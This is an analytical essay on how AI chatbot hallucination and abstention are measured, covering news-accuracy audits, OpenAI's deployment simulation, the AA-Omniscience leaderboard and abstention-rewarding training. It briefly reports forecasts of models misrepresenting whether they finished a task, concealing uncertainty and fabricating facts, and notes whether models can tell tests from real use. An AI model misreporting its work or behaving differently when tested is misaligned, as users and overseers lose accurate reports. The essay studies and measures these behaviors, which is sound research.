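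That is a good result for such recent news, since fast-moving stories were among the assistants' weakest areas in the EBU study. But the two studies can't be used together to show a trend, because a grader checking one fact from a news report doesn't consider context and attribution, as a journalist does when judging an answer about whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator.

### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, has instead reported a rise in errors. It regularly asks ten leading chatbots about false claims circulating in the news. For each claim, it writes a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request written as if from someone trying to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 18% of their replies in August 2024 and in 35% a year later.

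Much of this rise occurred because the chatbots abstained less often. As EBU notes, they gave no answer 31% of the time in NewsGuard's 2024 audit and 0% of the time in 2025, after they had gained web search. Among the replies that did give an answer, the false share rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, roughly half the original increase. This remaining increase could come from unreliable websites that the chatbots found through search, or from the 2025 audit using a different set of false claims.

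The audits have two weaknesses as measures of ordinary accuracy. Every prompt concerns a falsehood and many push the chatbot to accept it, but few users ask questions like that. The samples are also small. Each chatbot gives 30 replies, three for each of ten claims, so a rate of 35% has a margin of error of at least 17 points. The combined rate for all ten chatbots is also based on only ten claims, so a few especially convincing ones could change it a lot.

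NPR and NewsGuard ran a related test in 2026, using false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and passed them on uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The test used different claims from the earlier audits, so it doesn't show that chatbots have improved since 2025.

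### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI estimates how a new model will behave in ordinary use by replaying past ChatGPT conversations. The new model rewrites the last reply in each conversation, and an automatic judge labels it. The share of replies with each label is the forecast, which OpenAI can check after release by labeling real replies in the same way. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tests of this method, called deployment simulation.

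The conversations are a sample of what people ask, so the results don't depend on a test writer's choice of questions. Models also seem unable to tell the replays from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, whereas it correctly classified some conventional tests almost every time.

OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering 20 kinds of bad behavior. It registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the model's release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. The forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a behavior with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast at 15 or about 7. Some forecasts were off by roughly a factor of ten.

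Many of the largest errors came from imperfect replays, for example when a reply depended on a web search whose results had changed. People may also ask a new model different things than they asked the old one. The method can't measure behavior that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages.

### What the simulation found for GPT-5.6

The GPT-5.6 card contains the most relevant forecasts. OpenAI predicted that, compared with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol would conceal uncertainty 10% less often and misrepresent whether it had finished a task about 30% less often. It also predicted a rise in fabricated facts, but did not list that rise among the changes that seemed statistically significant.

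A 10% change is much smaller than the typical error, since estimates are usually off by a factor of about 1.5. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than that suggests, because OpenAI simulated both models, and errors that affect both simulations equally cancel out. But its significance test was lenient. At the threshold it used, about one in ten unchanged behaviors would appear to have changed, and OpenAI didn't correct for testing several at once.

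OpenAI's judge for fabricated facts is also imprecise, and when a behavior is rare, false alarms can reverse the apparent trend. Suppose that 20 in 100,000 replies contain a fabricated fact, and that the judge catches all of them but wrongly flags another 80. The measured rate is 100 in 100,000. If a new model halves the real fabrications to 10 but its style causes 92 false alarms, the measured rate rises to 102. The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the model fabricates more.

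The category of fabricated facts is also much narrower than factual error in general. OpenAI calls the rate of fabricated facts very low, but in December 2025 it reported major factual errors in 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses (5,800 in 100,000) to prompts that resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The simulation looks for misaligned behavior, partly by reading the model's reasoning, so it probably catches deliberate fabrication, but an unintentional error, such as a wrong date, leaves no sign of misalignment to detect.

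No one has yet fairly checked the forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use, because OpenAI changed its method too much between cards. OpenAI says such a check is a priority for future models. The best evidence about factual errors in ordinary ChatGPT use still comes from OpenAI's set of representative prompts, on which GPT-5 made far fewer errors than o3. This is good evidence of a large improvement in 2025, but the developer produced it, and OpenAI's later cards use other sets of prompts.

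### Do test scores predict ordinary errors?

A direct answer would require testing many models on a benchmark, having professionals or users record the errors they find in the same models' everyday work, and measuring how well the benchmark scores correlate with those errors. Such studies seem to be rare, partly because the data are private. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations, so the companies that built the models hold the most informative evidence.

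The closest evidence on whether difficult prompts predict error rates in ordinary use comes from OpenAI, which used both its usual sets of difficult prompts and deployment simulation to predict how often models would misbehave after release. For behaviors whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the difficult prompts were substantially worse at predicting both the direction of the change and the new rate. Most of the 20 behaviors were not factual errors, so the comparison doesn't settle how well difficult prompts predict those. But the user-flagged prompts that OpenAI now uses for hallucinations are also difficult, which is some reason to doubt that they predict ordinary error rates well.

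Outsiders can partly make up for the lack of data by using public conversations. OpenAI repeated its simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, but they still identified the better of two models more often than chance. A university group could use the same conversations and a fact-checking grader to compare models from several companies.

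Closed-book scores also probably miss many everyday errors, such as outdated information, which was one of the most common problems in the EBU study. Three assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. SimpleQA excludes questions whose answers change over time, so a model could get a perfect score on it and still make this mistake. Tests of long answers with search, such as HalluHard, are probably closer to ordinary use, but they are newer and have fewer results to compare over time.

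### Why users may meet as many errors as before

Users may not see fewer errors even if error rates have fallen on every kind of question, because people tend to give better models harder work. Suppose an old model gets 2% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones wrong, and a new model halves both rates. A user who asks the old model 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones gets 3.8 wrong answers on average. If the same user asks the new model 70 easy questions and 30 hard ones, the average is 3.7.

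Real questions vary at least this much in difficulty. In the EBU study, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake.

Longer answers have a similar effect. If a new model makes half as many errors per claim but twice as many claims per answer, about the same share of its answers will contain an error. Long tasks can be worse, because a model may build on an early mistake.

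Assistants also answer more of the questions they receive. A user who would once have got a refusal about a breaking story may now get a wrong answer, as happened in NewsGuard's 2025 audit. People can therefore encounter more errors even while the share of answers that are wrong falls.

Wider use raises the total number of errors, though not the number each person sees. The Reuters Institute's annual survey found that 10% of respondents used AI chatbots for news in 2026, up from 7% in 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). If each person asks as many questions as before, the error rate has to fall by 30% to keep the total constant. For comparison, the share of answers with a significant issue fell by 27% between the BBC's two rounds.

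The harm also depends on how many errors people catch. In BBC research cited by the EBU, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately. If people check less as models improve, each remaining error will do more damage. Someone who trusts an assistant that is wrong once in 50 answers could be misled more often than someone who checks every answer from an assistant that is wrong once in 10.

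## Whether publishing the scores caused the gains

Developers had reasons to reduce false answers before anyone published a leaderboard, so a new public test didn't necessarily cause the gains that followed it. Publication may also have done more to make models abstain than to increase what they know, because developers can make a model abstain more by changing only its later training, while adding many new facts usually requires a new or larger model.

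### What would count as evidence

Four kinds of evidence would support the claim that a public measure caused a gain:

- The developer said that it trained for the measure.
- The change came after publication.
- The model improved more on the published measure than on similar unpublished ones.
- Developers that ignored the measure didn't improve as much.

A developer's statement is useful only if it names the measure, since nearly every developer says it wants fewer hallucinations. Timing is weak evidence by itself, because companies release so many models that some will improve after any given date. The last two kinds of evidence matter most, because they can rule out causes that affect every test or every developer.

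AA-Omniscience is a good case to study because it has a clear starting date, November 16, 2025, and its makers wanted to influence training. Jackson and colleagues released 600 of the questions to help labs make models more reliable.

### Zhipu, xAI and Google

Zhipu released GLM-4.7 in December 2025 and GLM-5 in February 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026), the net score rose from −36 to −1 and the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of non-correct replies) fell by 56 percentage points, because GLM-5 abstained more. These figures imply that GLM-5 answered slightly fewer questions correctly than GLM-4.7. If GLM-4.7's hallucination rate was 90%, for example, it got about 28% of the questions right and 64% wrong, while GLM-5 got 25% right and 26% wrong. The whole gain therefore came from abstention, even though Zhipu had roughly doubled the model's size.

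Zhipu benefited from this change. GLM-5 scored eight points higher than GLM-4.7 on Artificial Analysis' general intelligence index, partly because it hallucinated less. At the current index's weights, a 56-point drop in the hallucination rate adds 2.8 points to the score. The news site VentureBeat put the low hallucination rate in its headline, *z.ai's open source GLM-5 achieves record low hallucination rate* (2026).

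Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), confirms that the company trained against hallucination, listing "knowledge hallucinations" among the errors that one stage of reinforcement learning was meant to minimize. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training favors those that earn higher rewards.) However, the report describes no reward for abstaining at that stage, and Zhipu tested world knowledge with SimpleQA and Chinese SimpleQA. Zhipu writes that real-world experience matters more than leaderboards, though its main results include scores from another Artificial Analysis test. The company was evidently following Artificial Analysis' work, but the report doesn't establish that AA-Omniscience prompted the change.

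xAI's hallucination rate fell from 64% for Grok 4 to 22% for Grok 4.20, a record when The Decoder covered it in March 2026. A later version reached 17%. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20*, a product page for customers who use the model through Google, advertises "extremely low hallucination rates" without explaining how xAI achieved them. The low rate was clearly useful for marketing. But xAI had published reduced hallucination rates for Grok 4.1 in the same month that AA-Omniscience appeared, so it must have started working on the problem earlier.

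Google's models changed most, from 91% for Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon on version 1.1 of the test. That December, Google DeepMind (2025) was still promoting accuracy, reporting that Gemini 3 Pro had reduced the error rate by 55% on FACTS Search and 35% on FACTS Parametric. It counted every declined question as an error. Google's later move toward abstention went against the incentives in its own tests, which makes an outside influence more plausible. That influence could have been AA-Omniscience or customers.

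### The same models on two tests

*Jais 3* (2026), a November report on six Arabic-focused models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and its partners, tests models from many companies on both AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified. Both tests are public, but developers usually report SimpleQA Verified as a single accuracy figure, which gives them no reason to teach models to abstain.

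| Abstentions, % of non-correct replies | AA-Omniscience | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 92 | 45 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 83 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46 | 63 |
| ALLaM-7B | 20 | 4 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 16 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 1 |

Nemotron 3 Ultra and Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained often on AA-Omniscience and almost never on SimpleQA Verified. Training for AA-Omniscience could explain this difference, but so could the benchmark's standard prompt, which tells models that abstaining is better than answering wrongly.

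ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B, two Arabic-focused models released before AA-Omniscience, also abstained more on it, by 16 and 8 points. Their developers couldn't have trained for it, so the prompt or the questions must explain those gaps. The gaps for Nemotron 3 Ultra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are much larger, but newer models also tend to follow instructions better. Running SimpleQA Verified with AA-Omniscience's instructions could settle this.

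The Jais 3 models abstained in 70% to 86% of their non-correct replies on AA-Omniscience and 80% to 94% on SimpleQA Verified. The team says it reports abstention separately from knowledge because of the argument by Kalai and colleagues that accuracy scores reward guessing. This is direct evidence that the argument influenced how a developer evaluates its models, but weaker evidence that it influenced training, because the team says it "did not isolate which part of the training produces the behavior".

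The models also abstained too often. Judging by its published scores, the largest Jais 3 model answered about 3% of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly and 6% wrongly, and declined the other 91%. Declining every question would have given it a better net score. When the team told the models to think less, abstentions made up under 3% of their non-correct replies and their F-scores rose. At high effort, the models were evidently declining some questions they could have answered.

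### Training that rewards abstention

Publishing a score can increase abstention only if developers know how to train models to abstain. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple method. The model writes several answers to each question, and each correct answer earns 1 point, each abstention 0 and each wrong answer −1. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

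Suppose a model attempts a question twice, abstaining once and giving a wrong answer once. Training for accuracy treats both as failures, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either. Under TruthRL, the average reward is −0.5, so the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. If the other attempt had been correct, training would have favored it over the abstention.

The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B for accuracy and another with TruthRL. The figures are averages over four sets of questions, without retrieved documents. The abstention figures can be calculated from the other two columns.

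| % of questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Trained for accuracy | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Trained with TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

Training for accuracy eliminated abstention and increased wrong answers. TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half and reduced correct answers by about one per 100 questions. With retrieved documents, the copy trained for accuracy got 52.2% right and 47.7% wrong, compared with 44.4% and 18.8% for TruthRL. This is good evidence that the scoring rule used in training affects how much a model guesses, at least for small models.

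TruthRL's reward is AA-Omniscience's net score applied to one answer at a time, so a developer that wanted a higher net score could train for it directly. But TruthRL came out two months before AA-Omniscience, so researchers didn't need the leaderboard to think of that reward.

Later work suggests that the reward for abstaining needs some tuning. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards can significantly reduce wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) found simpler methods less effective for AI agents that search. Adding refusals to the training examples produced refusal rates of only 11% to 13%, whether refusals made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples. Making 20% of the questions in reinforcement learning unanswerable raised refusals to 29%,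 but lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 42.5%.

Training can also get stuck when a model abstains on every attempt at a question, because all the attempts earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) deals with this kind of collapse.

### Developers whose models kept guessing

OpenAI's researchers published their case for penalizing guesses in September 2025. Seven months later, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 86% of the AA-Omniscience questions it didn't answer correctly. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, was 94% in the Jais team's tests. Among OpenAI's flagship models, the rate seems to have fallen only with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, whose published scores imply a rate of at most about 60%.

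OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini had already declined about half of the SimpleQA questions in August 2025, so a lack of technique can't explain the delay. The company more likely prioritized other goals for its flagships, such as accuracy or satisfying users who prefer an answer. Publishing the scores was evidently not enough to change those priorities quickly.

*Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a June blog post on arrowtsx.dev, reports a hallucination rate of 94% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and 28% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Both companies are Chinese, release models that anyone can download, and could see the same leaderboard, yet their models hallucinated at very different rates.

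V4 Pro therefore shows that publishing the scores doesn't always lead models to abstain. It could also support a causal effect if DeepSeek ignored the measure while Zhipu trained for it, but showing that would require separate evidence of what DeepSeek's staff were trying to do. It would be circular to infer from a bad score that they ignored the measure, and then use the same score as evidence that ignoring it matters.

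Ordinary training may well push models toward guessing. *KARL* (2026) cites earlier findings that standard reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers tends to make models more confident and less likely to abstain. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that once training had reinforced one of a model's own false answers, the model was less likely to choose "none of the above" on a multiple-choice version of the question. The models didn't forget these false answers as training continued. If these results are typical, the large increases in abstention at Zhipu, xAI and Google were probably deliberate, whatever the motive.

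### Other explanations

Larger models store more facts, which probably explains much of the rise in accuracy, but size explains abstention poorly. When AA-Omniscience launched, Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B had one of the lowest hallucination rates, 51%, and a higher net score than larger versions of Kimi K2. Meta had released the Llama model in July 2024, after training it to decline questions it consistently got wrong. Developers could therefore produce fairly cautious models well before this leaderboard existed.

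Web search can't raise a closed-book score directly, but training a model to search might make it more cautious. The Jais team's data included examples of an agent searching Wikipedia for facts that the model had got wrong. A model trained this way could learn to recognize gaps in its knowledge and abstain when it has no search tool.

Customer demand is a stronger alternative explanation for the gains. Google Cloud describes business search systems that find one piece of an answer and guess the rest, and a newer design that has the model evaluate its own findings. Companies would want fewer such guesses even if nobody ranked models. But the effect of demand is hard to separate from that of publication, because customers use published scores to compare models, and a leaderboard may itself lead them to ask for fewer hallucinations.

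Lawsuits and regulators also give companies a reason to avoid false statements, as Texas's case against Pieces Technologies shows. But legal risk doesn't explain the order of events well, because Zhipu's models changed before OpenAI's, even though OpenAI presumably faced at least as much legal risk in the United States.

Some developers' models may have learned to abstain by imitating other models. The Jais team trained on recordings of MiniMax-M3 doing tasks, and MiniMax-M3 abstains often on AA-Omniscience. This can't fully explain Jais 3's behavior, since the largest Jais 3 model abstained about twice as often as MiniMax-M3 on SimpleQA Verified, and at least some of the recordings were of office work rather than factual questions. Imitation is also an unreliable way to learn when to abstain, because the model being trained and the one it imitates can answer different questions correctly.

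AA-Omniscience probably gave companies that already cared about hallucination a reason to prioritize abstention more. GLM-5 is the most convincing case because of its timing and because its gain came entirely from abstention. There is much less reason to think that publishing scores made models more knowledgeable.

### How to test the claim

The private questions in AA-Omniscience can't show whether publishing the scores caused the gains, because a model trained to do well on the measure should improve on them too. A research group could instead write a closed-book test with different topics and instructions, and keep its existence secret until the study ended. It could get results without waiting years, because many older models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Meta can still be downloaded. The questions would have to concern facts from before the oldest model's training ended.

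The group would then compare how much models changed on each test after November 2025. Suppose the average hallucination rate of new models fell from 80% to 40% on AA-Omniscience but only from 80% to 65% on the secret test. The 15-point drop could be general progress, and the additional 25 points on AA-Omniscience would be an estimate of the effect of publication.

That estimate would be too low if training for AA-Omniscience also made models more careful elsewhere. The researchers could check for this wider effect by asking developers in confidence when they began using AA-Omniscience in development, then seeing whether the early adopters' models also improved sooner on the secret test.

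A smaller study is already possible with Jais 3, because its developers have released versions of each model from every stage of training, and the models they started from are also public. Running AA-Omniscience on all of these models would show when the abstention appeared, and whether it came from the developers' training or from the starting models.
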